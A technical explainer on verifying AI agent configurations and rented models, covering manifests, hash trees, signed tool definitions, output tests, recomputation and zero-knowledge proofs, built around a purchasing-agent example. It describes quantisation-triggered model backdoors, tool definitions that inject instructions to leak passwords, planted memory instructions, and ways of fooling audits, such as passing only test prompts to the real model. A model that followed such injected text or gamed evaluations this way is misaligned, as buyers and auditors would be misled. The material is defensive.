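| Chat template | Marks which text comes from the operator, the user or a tool | A seller's product description is marked as the operator's instructions |
| Inference engine | Calculates outputs from the weights | An update cuts off long inputs |
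| Sampling settings | Control how much randomness goes into each output | The agent makes unusual choices more often |
| System prompt | Gives the model its standing instructions | A new line tells it to ignore delivery times |
| Policy | Sets limits such as the €5,000 per order | The limit rises to €50,000 |
| Enforcement code | Applies the policy to each order | The runtime records a violation but places the order anyway |
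| Tool definitions | Describe each tool and give its address | The payment tool's address leads to another server |

To rely on a policy, a supplier has to verify both the policy file and the code that enforces it. If it verifies only the file, it knows that a file on the server contains the number 5,000, but not that anything happens when an order exceeds that number.

Quantisation can change how a model behaves as well as how much storage it needs. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) cites research in which attackers prepared models that appear harmless at full precision but misbehave once quantised, with a success rate of 88.7 percent. An auditor who tests only the full-precision release therefore hasn't tested the quantised file that the wholesaler runs.

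### The purchasing agent's manifest

The wholesaler lists these components in a manifest and needs one hash to summarise it. It could hash the whole list at once, but a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, is more useful. The wholesaler hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash, the root, is left. Each step is

parent = H(left || right)

The manifest here has eight entries. The wholesaler has merged its adapter into the weights and stores them at two bytes each, so one entry covers the weights, adapter and quantisation. The tokenizer and chat template share another entry, and the enforcement code is in the container image.

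The toy function that stood in for SHA-256 in the boot example works here too. It multiplies the left value by 7, adds the right value and keeps the last two digits. This is the whole tree before and after somebody raises the spending limit:

| Level | What the hash covers | Limit €5,000 | Limit €50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Weights | 31 | 31 |
| Entry | Tokenizer and chat template | 64 | 64 |
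| Entry | Inference engine | 22 | 22 |
| Entry | Sampling settings | 15 | 15 |
| Entry | System prompt | 57 | 57 |
| Entry | Tool definitions | 40 | 40 |
| Entry | Spending policy | 26 | **72** |
| Entry | Container image | 83 | 83 |
| Pair | Weights, tokenizer and template | 81 | 81 |
| Pair | Engine and sampling settings | 69 | 69 |
| Pair | System prompt and tool definitions | 39 | 39 |
| Pair | Policy and container image | 65 | **87** |
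| Half | Everything about the model | 36 | 36 |
| Half | Everything about the agent's job | 38 | **60** |
| Root | The whole manifest | 90 | **12** |

Four of the fifteen hashes change, forming a path from the spending policy to the root. The supplier can tell from the new root that something changed, and can compare the two manifests to see that the policy changed and the model didn't.

The tree also lets the wholesaler prove one entry without showing the others. Suppose the supplier wants to see the spending policy, and the wholesaler doesn't want to reveal its prompt. It sends the policy file and three hashes: 83 for the container image, 39 for the prompt and tools, and 36 for the model. The supplier hashes the policy file, gets 26, and works upwards:

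1. 7 × 26 + 83 = 265, so the pair is 65.
2. 7 × 39 + 65 = 338, so the half is 38.
3. 7 × 36 + 38 = 290, so the root is 90.

If the quote also contains the root, 90, the policy file belongs to the manifest that the loader measured. With SHA-256, the wholesaler couldn't find a different policy file that gave the same root. A manifest with a thousand entries would need only ten extra hashes.

The root serves as the configuration hash that the wholesaler records beside the agent's name.

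### Hashing a large model

Most entries are small files that take almost no time to hash. The weights are the exception. If the model has 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, the file is 140 GB, and at 2 GB per second hashing it takes

140 GB ÷ 2 GB/s = 70 seconds

This happens each time the model loads, not with every order. It is a nuisance if the wholesaler starts extra copies to handle a busy hour, but it doesn't matter for a copy that runs for a week.

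Sharif proposes hashing each layer of a large model separately and combining the results in a Merkle tree. A server could then hash the whole model in about nine seconds by processing eight layers at once, if its storage can deliver 16 GB per second.

Avoiding repeat measurements also saves time. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a system that runs agents inside TEEs and measures only the components added since the last measurement. If two agents share a 140 GB model and differ only in a 200 MB adapter, adding the second agent requires hashing only the adapter, which takes a tenth of a second at 2 GB per second.

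The loader should hash the weights as it reads them into protected memory. If it hashes the file on an ordinary disk and later reads it again to load it, the host can swap the file in between.

### Model signing

The supplier also needs a reference value for the weights, preferably from the model's developer instead of the wholesaler.

To sign a model, the developer hashes its files, signs the list of hashes and publishes the signature with the model. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, supports model signing through Sigstore, a set of tools for signing software.

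Sharif points out that Sigstore covers stored model files, not the outputs a model produces. The signature shows who released a file, but not whether a server has loaded it. The wholesaler could keep a correctly signed model on its disk for inspection and run a different one. A signature also stays valid after the developer withdraws a version with a known fault, so a person checking it could accept that version unless the developer has published a warning and the person has read it.

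The verifier therefore has to compare the developer's signed hash with the hash of the loaded weights in the quote.

Sharif's draft extends the signatures into a chain that covers the model's whole lifecycle. The developer signs a record of the training data, then a second record, for the weights, that includes the hash of the first. Whoever quantises the model signs another record, which links the quantised model to the original and lists the rounding error in each layer. Unusually large errors in one layer may indicate tampering, though an attacker who keeps changes within normal rounding error might pass this check.

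When a provider puts the model on a server, it signs a deployment record that links the weights to a new key. The server uses this key to sign every output, together with the time, a nonce, and hashes of the request and the weights. If the purchasing agent's model recommends an absurd price, the provider can't deny that the recommendation came from its service.

But a provider that controls the key can sign the output of one model with the hash of another. Preventing this requires restricting the key to software that has measured the weights, and the supplier needs a quote to confirm that restriction. The format has a field for the quote, which matters more to the supplier than the signatures around it. Sharif also lets recipients choose whether to compare the weight hash with known versions, and a recipient that skips this step learns only which model the provider named. The draft is an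 individual proposal, and this version was due to expire on 2 October 2026.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

An operator that rents a model may lose access to it without warning. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models remained available. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order (3)* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

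Any agent that depended on one of these models had to stop or move to another. Anthropic's statement doesn't mention particular agents. Easton's *A US export directive swapped the model running me*, a post written in the voice of an agent called ColonistOne, is the only available account of a switch. It describes a move from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, with no proof beyond the word of the agent's operator. Easton criticizes this lack of proof in the post, because the agent's public profile had a field for its model, but the operator filled it in by hand.

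If the wholesaler rented its model, the supplier would be in the same position. The manifest wouldn't help much, because the wholesaler can't hash weights it doesn't have, so its entry for the weights would only be a hash of the model's name.

Easton proposes that the provider sign a receipt for each message, with the model's name, the time, and hashes of the request and response. Signing once per session isn't enough, since the model can change during a conversation. A government that can order a provider to withdraw a model might also order it to sign false receipts, so the provider would add each receipt to a public append-only log. The log would reveal missing receipts, but not receipts that name the wrong model.

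### What the hash of a tool covers

The purchasing agent has a catalogue tool and a payment tool, and both run on other companies' servers. The wholesaler can hash each tool's definition, but it can't inspect the machine that runs the tool's code.

Suppose the payment tool's definition reads "Pays an approved supplier. Amount in euros." Two different things can go wrong after the wholesaler approves it.

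The tool's provider may change the definition, for example by adding an instruction to include the buyer's password with each payment. The model may follow this instruction as if the wholesaler had written it. In MCP, a server can change its tools during a connection, so a check at start-up isn't enough. The runtime should compare every definition it receives with the hash in the manifest and block any that differ.

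*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) describes ETDI, a proposal to sign MCP's tool definitions and fix the content of each version. A provider could then change a description only by issuing a new version. This protects the wholesaler against an outsider who alters the definition, but a dishonest provider can still sign a harmful version, so somebody at the wholesaler has to read each new version before approving it.

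Alternatively, the provider may change the program without changing the definition. The catalogue tool could start listing sellers that pay a commission ahead of others, or the payment tool could start treating amounts as dollars. The definition's hash, the root of the manifest and everything in the quote would still match.

The wholesaler can run the tool inside its own container image, where the loader measures the program, but the catalogue also depends on live prices, which can't be hashed in advance. It can require the tool's server to provide its own attestation quote. Or it can limit the damage by having the runtime compare each price with past orders and flag anything unusual for a person to approve. Only this last option works if the tool's provider refuses to cooperate.

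### Binding a certificate to a list of tools

Zhou makes the list of tools part of the agent's certificate. Identity systems generally keep a certificate valid even if the agent later acquires more tools. For example, an agent allowed to write and test code could add a web browser from a plug-in marketplace, and its certificate would still verify.

In Zhou's design, the issuer records the identifier, version and hash of each tool, puts the list into a fixed format and adds the list's hash to the certificate. Later, when the agent asks for access to something, the verifier hashes its current list. It allows the request only if

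hash of current tools = hash in certificate

The recorded hash covers the source code of an open-source tool, but only the public description of a closed-source one. Zhou acknowledges that a provider could change a closed-source tool's code without changing its description.

The certificate also gives the model's provider, name and version, but not a hash of its weights. It has no field for the system prompt. It leaves out memory and conversation history on purpose, because Zhou distinguishes what an agent can do, which changes rarely and should need new approval when it does, from what it has read, which changes constantly.

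Zhou, who works at the company Genupixel and is the paper's only author, tested a prototype against 12 attack scenarios. Nine are automated unit tests, which check that the program rejects a particular bad input. Zhou says that these validate the algorithm, not its resistance to real attackers. In two others, which involve malicious text in a tool's output, the system doesn't stop the attack but keeps records that help investigators trace it. The last relies on running the model again and comparing the outputs.

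In a separate experiment, Zhou tried seven attacks on a pipeline of five agents that made real calls to Claude models. The prototype detected all seven, with no false alarms in 90 normal runs. OAuth and a standard logging system detected none, since neither was built to check tool lists or model names. One attack replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and the prototype detected it because the name didn't match the certificate. If a provider had served a smaller model under the old name, the prototype could have detected the change only by testing the outputs.

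The abstract gives an overhead of about 10.8 milliseconds per pipeline run. The detailed results give 10.0 milliseconds in a run of about 60 seconds, and writing records accounts for 91 percent of that overhead. The speed seems plausible because hashing a short list and verifying a few signatures take little computation. The paper reports no independent test of the system's security.

Reviewing frequent updates is a bigger burden than the computing time they need. Zhou calculates that ten tools with weekly updates need about 520 certificate operations a year, each taking less than 100 microseconds, but somebody should also review all 520 updates. To reduce this work, Zhou allows a certificate to cover a range of versions, such as any release of a search tool from 2.0 up to the next major version. The certificate then no longer specifies the exact code, so a malicious update within the range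 would pass.

If the wholesaler's runtime reports the agent's current tools, a dishonest wholesaler can send the supplier the approved list while the agent uses other tools. Zhou argues that a TEE doesn't solve this problem, because an attested agent can still acquire tools silently. That is true if the attestation quote covers only the program that started. But if the measured runtime refuses every tool that isn't in the manifest, the supplier can rely on that refusal without trusting the wholesaler's report.

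### What changes while the agent runs

The manifest leaves out memory, along with the web pages and documents that the agent retrieves. Yet an entry such as "always prefer this seller" can affect an order as much as a change to the system prompt. The wholesaler could deal with this in different ways:

| Method | What the supplier can learn | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hash the memory again before each order | Whether the memory has changed | Whether the change was harmless |
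| Log every change | What changed, when, and where it came from | The harm done before anyone reads the log |
| Measure only the rules for making changes | What kinds of changes the runtime allows | Whether an allowed entry is true |

Hashing the memory again takes little compute, but the purchasing agent's memory changes with every order, so its hash never matches a reference value. The hash is useful mainly for checking continuity. If each order includes the memory's hash before and after, and the "before" hash doesn't match the previous order's "after" hash, somebody may have wiped the memory or restored an old copy. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Omega applies a similar method to individual requests. It measures the input, the user's policy and the result, and combines them with the existing measurements of the model and code in one report.

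A log is better for investigations. Each entry includes the hash of the one before, so the wholesaler can't remove an entry from the middle without detection. If the agent starts buying from one seller at any price, an investigator can use the log to find the product description that contained the planted instruction, though the wholesaler may already have paid for 40 pallets of overpriced tape.

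The manifest can include the rules for changing the agent's memory, because they stay the same between releases. For example, the runtime could allow only four fields in each note on a supplier: name, price, delivery time and date. It would then reject "always prefer this seller", which fits none of them. A supplier could still get a false delivery time into the memory, and the agent would lose anything it might have learned from free text.

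This method works well for new tools. The manifest can contain the public key of the wholesaler's tool reviewer and a rule that the runtime accepts only tool definitions whose signatures verify with that key. The agent can then receive a new tool without a new manifest, but the supplier has to trust the reviewer. For retrieved documents, logging each document's hash and source is more practical, since the agent may read hundreds in a day.

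The purchasing agent can combine these methods. Its manifest contains the rules, the runtime records each change the rules allow in a log, and every order includes the hash of the latest log entry. The supplier doesn't have to read the log unless there is a dispute.

A verifier can also check what the agent does instead of what is in its memory. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), which deals with agents on shared supercomputers, derives limits from the job that an agent is authorised to do and attests whether its observed actions stayed within them. This could reveal a hijacked agent even if nobody had thought to measure what hijacked it. But it depends on somebody writing good limits, and an order for tape at twice the normal price may be within all of them.

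### AgentDID's checks at the time of interaction

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the facts about an agent into static attributes and dynamic states. Static attributes include the agent's model and the tools the agent can use. An issuer checks these once and signs credentials for them, which the agent stores and presents with its decentralised identifier. Dynamic states include the agent's workload, its current context and whether its tools are working. Another agent checks these by setting a challenge just before the two agents interact.

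One challenge is a readiness probe. In the example, the agent must summarise a text, fetch the current date with one tool and compute the text's SHA-256 hash with another, all before a deadline. The other is a context check, in which both agents hash their record of the conversation so far and the agent under test signs its result. If the hashes differ, one of the agents has lost or altered part of the conversation.

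Xu and colleagues tested the protocol themselves on an Ethereum test network, with Alibaba's Qwen models. The full protocol took about 13.5 seconds, whether one pair of agents ran it or 50 pairs ran it at once. Authentication took about 6.5 seconds, mostly spent waiting for the blockchain. The readiness probe took about as long, and the context check took less than a second. They measured speed and cost, and argued for the protocol's security with a proof.

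Thirteen seconds is acceptable before a €5,000 order, but the supplier can't conclude from the probe that the original model is running, because a capable replacement could also summarise a text and call two tools. The correct hash doesn't show which tool computed it either, since any program can compute SHA-256. The proof does cover readiness, because its definition of readiness is passing this kind of test.

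The context check covers only the conversation both sides share. If the purchasing agent has a private instruction to mislead the supplier, the two hashes will still match. The check works well for finding accidental faults, such as a server that restarted and lost half the conversation. The model counts as a static attribute, so a model swap between credential checks would go unnoticed. Treating the model as static seems too optimistic after June 2026.

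### Keeping the prompt secret

The wholesaler's prompt may describe how much it is willing to pay, so it won't show the prompt to a supplier. It can still commit to it, which means publishing a value that fixes the prompt without revealing it:

commitment = SHA-256(random value || prompt)

Without the random value, a supplier could hash thousands of likely prompts and look for a match. This would be easy for a short prompt and trivial for an entry such as the sampling settings. With 32 random bytes in front, the supplier would have to guess those as well. The wholesaler keeps the random value secret and puts the commitment into the manifest as the prompt's entry.

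The loader has both the prompt and the random value, and it recomputes the commitment from them before the agent starts. The supplier can therefore tell from the quote that the agent is using the prompt the wholesaler committed to, and that it is the same one as last month. In a dispute, the wholesaler can give a court the prompt and the random value, and the court can confirm that the wholesaler hasn't substituted a more innocent version.

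But the supplier can't judge the instructions in the prompt, which may include inventing competing offers or disputing every invoice over €1,000. If the commitment changes, the supplier can't tell whether the wholesaler corrected a spelling mistake in the prompt or added one of these instructions.

Zhou's paper includes a more flexible certificate method that uses BBS+ signatures. It lets an agent prove that a hidden field meets a condition, for example that its model is on an approved list, without revealing which model it is. Producing the proof takes about 14.7 milliseconds and checking it takes 13.8, compared with 97 microseconds for an ordinary certificate. The method works for fields with definite values, but nobody has a comparable formula for whether a prompt is honest.

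An auditor could read the prompt and sign a statement about it. The wholesaler could also run a public test program on the agent inside a TEE. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) lists research that uses TEEs this way to prove a model's performance, fairness or safety scores while keeping the model secret. For the purchasing agent, the program might simulate 1,000 negotiations and count how often the agent invents a competing offer. The quote would cover the test program, the commitment to the prompt and the result. The supplier could read the test before relying on the score, but the wholesaler could also read it and write a prompt that makes the agent behave well only in those 1,000 negotiations.

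The supplier can rely more on the spending policy, which the wholesaler has less reason to hide. If the policy is open and an auditor has read the code that enforces it, no secret prompt can get a single €7,000 order past the runtime, although a prompt can still make the agent split the purchase into two orders of €3,500.

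## Checking a model when its host offers no hardware evidence

Many operators rent a model instead of running one, sending prompts to a provider's servers through an API (an interface for programs) and getting text back. The manifest contains only a name for a rented model. Without a quote from the provider, the wholesaler has to find other evidence that the name is right, and the supplier depends on what the wholesaler finds.

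Providers can save money by serving a smaller model or one stored in fewer bits, and they also make mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks and stopped the software from choosing the most likely words. It also reports that, on rough statistics about tool calls, some providers' versions of the Kimi K2 model were only 61 to 72 percent similar to a reference version. A purchasing agent acts by calling tools, so such differences could easily affect its orders.

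### Statistical tests of outputs

The software picks each token (a word or part of one) partly at random, so the same model usually gives different answers to the same prompt. An auditor therefore has to compare many answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a two-sample test, a standard way to decide whether two sets of data come from the same source. The auditor sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects several answers to each prompt from both.

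The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The auditor compares only answers to the same prompt and calculates

MMD = (average similarity of two reference answers) + (average similarity of two provider answers) − 2 × (average similarity of one of each)

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. Suppose two reference answers agree at 20 of 50 positions on average, and so do two provider answers. If both sets come from the same model, a mixed pair, with one answer from each set, should also agree at about 20 positions, and the result is 20 + 20 − 2 × 20 = 0. If mixed pairs agree at only 14, the result is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. To check whether chance could explain the 12, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles give 12 or more, the auditor concludes that the sources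 differ.

A test's power is the chance that it flags an endpoint (the address where a provider serves a model) when something really is wrong. With 25 prompts and ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent against quantised and watermarked models. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. When Gao and colleagues swapped whole models, the test detected every swap except some between closely related Llama models, where its power was around 75 percent.

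They then tested 31 endpoints that served Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 per audit, and flagged 11. A flag doesn't prove fraud, since an undisclosed setting can also change the outputs. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the audited companies. All of Together AI's endpoints passed.

The test works best against a provider that makes the same change to every answer. A provider can avoid detection by changing only some of them. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that when only 20 percent of the answers came from a quantised model, the test detected the substitution about 5 percent of the time, which is how often it flags an honest provider by chance. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the advertised model.

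Cai and colleagues also tried several simpler checks:

- They trained classifiers to tell a quantised model's text from the original's, and the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than a coin toss.
- They asked models to identify themselves. The answers rarely went beyond the family name and the developer, and a system prompt could often make a model give a false name.
- They ran benchmarks. Llama 3 70B scored 78.17 percent on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.84.
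- They compared log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each token. These are much more sensitive to changes in the weights, but 4 of the 11 providers they listed in March 2025 didn't return them.

Honest providers make auditing harder too, because they use different temperatures (the setting for randomness), penalties for repetition and default system prompts. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, allow for this. Their auditor runs the claimed model over each returned answer and calculates how surprising the answer is:

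z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

The auditor adjusts the temperature in this calculation until the batch as a whole looks as typical as possible, which removes most of the effect of legitimate settings. Then it counts the answers with z above 3 and flags the endpoint if there are more than five to eight out of 200, depending on the model and the length of the answers.

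When a substitute gave 10 percent of the answers to 200 requests, the test had a power of at least 69 percent in 13 of 16 settings, with a median of 99 percent. Across 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. Mei and colleagues, who work for TokenRhythm Technologies, also adapted Gao and colleagues' test to the same range of honest settings and found that it had no power against 10 percent substitution.

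Their own test is good at finding a different model but poor at finding a slightly worse version of the same one, which a provider might well choose as a substitute. When the previous release of a Qwen model stood in for the current one, its power was 33 percent on short answers. On long answers from the developer's own platform, its power was never above 7 percent, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers swapped. Endpoints with 4-bit weights passed the test on short answers.

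Output tests also need reference answers. If the wholesaler rents an open-weight model, an auditor can download the weights and run a copy for comparison. If it rents a closed model directly from the developer, the auditor has no independent copy and can only compare this month's answers with last month's. Either way, the result applies to a batch of answers and can't show which model chose a particular order.

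### Fingerprints

A fingerprint is a pattern that distinguishes one model's outputs from another's. A company can add one with a watermark, which slightly changes the model's word choices so that a detector can recognise the text later. Cai and colleagues point out that a company may use the same watermark on several models, in which case the watermark identifies the company but not the model.

Auditors can also use fingerprints that nobody deliberately added to a model. *KBF* (2026) uses questions near the limits of a model's knowledge. The auditor stores the official model's answers and later counts how many of a suspect endpoint's answers match them. In tests on 16 endpoints, this caught all 155 substitutions and wrongly rejected none of the 16 honest controls. The method needs only access to the official API, so it works for closed models that the wholesaler gets through a reseller.

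*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test and a fingerprinting tool called LLMmap to unofficial services that resell access to models. One reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" differed from the official versions on two benchmarks. The paper warns that a pass does not prove faithful service, because the test covers only the answers in the sample.

Another model can imitate a fingerprint because it is a kind of behaviour, and Mei and colleagues cite research in which providers could do this deliberately. It can also happen without any effort, as *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) found that a model that takes over a conversation can inherit the identity of the model that started it. A reseller could exploit this by having the advertised model answer the first few messages, then switching to a cheaper one while keeping the earlier text in the history. Agents are especially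 exposed because their context grows with every step.

The paper proposes giving the official model the same history as the suspect model and comparing their replies. It reports detection figures of 0.81 for closed models and 0.9 to 1.0 for models that the researchers ran themselves. Each check takes several calls to the official model, so an auditor wouldn't want to check every message.

### Recomputing answers

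Anyone with the weights can rerun the model on the same prompt. If they also know the random seed, the starting value for the provider's random choices, their output should match the provider's, but it often doesn't because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding.

The same model can give different answers to the same prompt because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, it rounds back to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A GPU keeps more digits but does billions of additions, and their order can depend on how many other customers' requests it is processing. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the software picks, and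 every later token may then change too. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran the same prompt through a large Qwen model 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different answers.

The same researchers also removed much of the variation by using GPU programs that add numbers in the same order no matter how many requests arrive together. If the model, software and hardware are the same, an auditor can then check whether two answers are identical. But providers use different GPUs and their own software, so most auditors still need a method that tolerates small differences.

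*TOPLOC* (2025) compares the model's internal activations, the numbers it calculates on the way to an answer. The provider takes the largest values from the last hidden layer (128 of them, according to Karvonen and colleagues), encodes them as a compact polynomial and sends it with the answer. The auditor runs the model over the finished text, recalculates the values and accepts the answer if the differences are below set thresholds. This is faster than generating the answer again, because a model can process existing text three to five times as fast as it generates new text.

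Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's thresholds were too loose to detect quantisation. They also describe a loophole that affects every check of this kind. The provider could generate the answer with a cheaper model, run the advertised model over the text once, and send the genuine activations from that run. The check would confirm that the advertised model had processed the text but could not show which model generated it.

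Their own method, Token-DiFR, closes the loophole by checking how the provider chose each token. Many systems add random noise to each token's score and take the highest total:

chosen token = the one with the highest (score + temperature × noise)

The provider and auditor agree on a seed, so both add the same noise to the token scores. If the auditor's best token has a total of 8.31 and the provider's choice has 8.30, rounding could explain the difference. If the provider's choice has 5.10, it probably came from another model or another setting. In tests, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly, and 300 tokens were enough to separate 4-bit models from the original almost perfectly. Small changes were harder to detect when honest providers used different GPUs, because the auditor then had to tolerate larger differences.

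A second method, Activation-DiFR, needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantisation, but it has the same loophole as TOPLOC and requires the provider to send extra data. Token-DiFR can work without the provider's help. If the wholesaler sets the temperature to zero, sampling adds no random noise and there is no seed to agree on, so the wholesaler can start checking a rented open-weight model today.

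#### How many answers to check

The wholesaler doesn't have to recompute everything. Let f be the fraction of answers that come from another model and k the number of answers it checks at random. If each check reliably detects a swap, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k

When f is 10 percent, 29 checks give a 95 percent chance of finding a swap, because the chance that all of them miss it, 0.9^29, is just under 0.05. The same 95 percent chance takes 299 checks when f is 1 percent and 2,995 when it is one answer in a thousand.

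If each check detects a swap only half the time, f × 0.5 replaces f in the formula, and the number of checks needed rises from 29 to 59. The same formula applies to false alarms. If a check wrongly flags 1 percent of honest answers, 299 checks of an honest provider have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one flag, so the wholesaler shouldn't accuse anyone based on a single flag.

The wholesaler should choose which answers to check after it has received them, so that the provider can't use the advertised model only for the audit, as it could with a known benchmark. By the time the wholesaler checks an answer, however, the agent may already have placed the order. Random checks work well against a provider that swaps models every day to save money, but they offer little protection against one that swaps a single answer to make the wholesaler buy 40 pallets of tape.

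### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A proof of inference avoids recomputation by the customer and, unlike a spot check, covers the particular answer that it comes with. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights. With each answer, it sends a mathematical proof that

answer = F(weights, prompt, seed)

where F is an exact description of the model's calculations. Checking the proof doesn't require the weights. If the proof also reveals nothing about them, it is a zero-knowledge proof, which a developer needs if its weights are secret.

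The proof is hard to produce because the provider must turn billions of multiplications into equations. Two older systems, zkLLM and *ZKTorch* (2025), took minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Karvonen and colleagues concluded in 2025 that zero-knowledge proofs were impractical, citing an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, but its proving time for a model the size of 2019's GPT-2 is partly extrapolated.

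That conclusion is now out of date, at least for models of moderate size. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves all the calculations for 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in about a minute and a half on one GPU. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic for a much larger model that uses only a small part of its weights for each token.

| System | Model | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
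|---|---|---|---|
| ZKTorch | Llama 2 7B | 2,646 s per token | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama 2 13B | 803 s per pass, plus 986 s for the commitment | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens; 398 s for 16,384 | No |
| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.7 s for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7B (16.15B per token) | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

Sable still takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, so 20 model calls for one order would add only $1.28. Each proof for the full Qwen2.5 model is about 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core, which is awkward for a supplier but manageable for an auditor.

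Sable is meant for open-weight models because it doesn't hide the weights. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after around 20,000 proofs. Anyone can recompute an open-weight model's commitment from the published files. For a closed model, a commitment shows that the provider is using the weights it committed to earlier, but the customer can't independently check which weights those are.

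A proof also needs an exact F, so Sable replaces the usual rounded arithmetic with whole numbers. This removes nondeterminism but changes the model slightly. On one set of texts, the most likely next token was the same as in the ordinary version at 86.3 percent of positions. The effect on ability seems small, since the two Qwen3 models stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The provider would have to serve the whole-number version to its customers, because the proof applies only to that version.

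Users should also find out how much of a reply a proof covers. By default, a FlashProve proof checks a single token, according to Solberg, who has built a competing system. An option checks every token, but by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check the random choices, and a reply that the provider cuts short still passes. A Sable proof covers every token, the random choices and the point where the reply ends.

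*FlashProve-Next* (2026), a newer design, ties each proof to the committed weights by checking randomly chosen columns of an encoded copy of them. The check happens inside the proof, so the columns' contents stay secret. The encoded copy takes up about 32 bytes per parameter. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the hashing example, that is 2.24 TB, compared with 140 GB for the weights. A provider needs only one encoded copy per model, however many customers use it.

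### VET: proving where a response came from

The supplier may have a more basic doubt than whether the provider serves the right model, because the provider's reply reaches it through the wholesaler's own software. A dishonest wholesaler could edit the reply or never call the provider at all. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem. VET, short for Verifiable Execution Traces, treats the agent's host as the adversary. The host is whoever controls the machine that runs the agent's code, which in this example is the wholesaler.

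Grigor and colleagues define an agent as a core (the language model) and a set of tools. A trace records the core's output, the tool calls and their results at each step of a run. An output is authentic if it appears in a valid trace of the agent, as text or as the input to a tool. The purchasing agent's order would count as an input to its payment tool.

#### The Agent Identity Document

The Agent Identity Document (AID) lists the core and every tool, and says how to verify each one. Its hash is the agent's identifier:

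agent ID = Hash(AID)

The sample document in the paper describes a trading bot:

| Component | What it is | How to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Core | `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` at OpenAI's API address | TLSNotary, with the protocol version and the notary's public key |
| Price tool | CoinGecko's price API | Agreement among a committee of seven machines |

Each entry also includes the hashes of two small programs, one that turns the agent's text into a web request and one that extracts the agent's text from the reply. A checker can run the same programs and confirm that the wholesaler didn't add anything on the way.

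Unlike the manifest, the AID also specifies the evidence for each part. Like any configuration hash, the AID's hash changes with every update, but it also changes when the notary replaces its key. The purchasing agent would therefore still need a stable name.

#### The composition theorem

Each component has its own method of proof, and a checker needs to know what they establish together. A method is complete if honest proofs always pass, and sound if an attacker has only a negligible chance of getting a false one accepted. The theorem states that if every component's method is complete and sound against a certain class of attackers, the combined method is complete and sound against

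Adv(agent) = Adv(core) ∩ Adv(tool 1) ∩ Adv(tool 2) ∩ …

Here Adv(core) is the class of attackers that the core's method can withstand, and ∩ means the attackers that belong to every class.

The checker verifies each component's proof and confirms that the pieces fit together, for example that the price in a tool's reply is the price the model received in the next step. If the checker still accepts a false output, at least one component's proof must be forged. With n proofs and a chance of at most ε of forging each one, the chance of any forgery is at most nε, which stays negligible for a run of reasonable length.

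An agent's evidence is therefore only as strong as its weakest part. If the purchasing agent uses a sound proof for its model but an unreliable one for its catalogue, the wholesaler can forge a price, and even a correctly run model will base its decision on the forged price.

#### Proofs of web traffic

VET can use TEEs or zero-knowledge proofs for components, but for rented models Grigor and colleagues chose Web Proofs, which need no changes at the provider. An ordinary record of an encrypted connection wouldn't convince the supplier. The wholesaler and the provider share the same keys during the connection, so the wholesaler could write a false reply and encrypt it correctly. A Web Proof adds a notary:

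1. The wholesaler connects to the provider with the notary's help, and neither of them can complete the connection alone.
2. The wholesaler sends its request and reads the reply, while the notary learns nothing about the contents.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the whole exchange.
4. The wholesaler shows the supplier this signature and chosen parts of the exchange, leaving out its API key.
5. The supplier checks the notary's signature and the server's identity, and uses the programs in the AID to confirm that the reply contains the output in question.

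An alternative is a TEE proxy, a protected program that forwards the traffic and attests to it. The proxy is faster, but it handles the text unencrypted, so a compromised TEE could expose the API key and the prompt. Grigor and colleagues recommend it mainly for public data such as prices.

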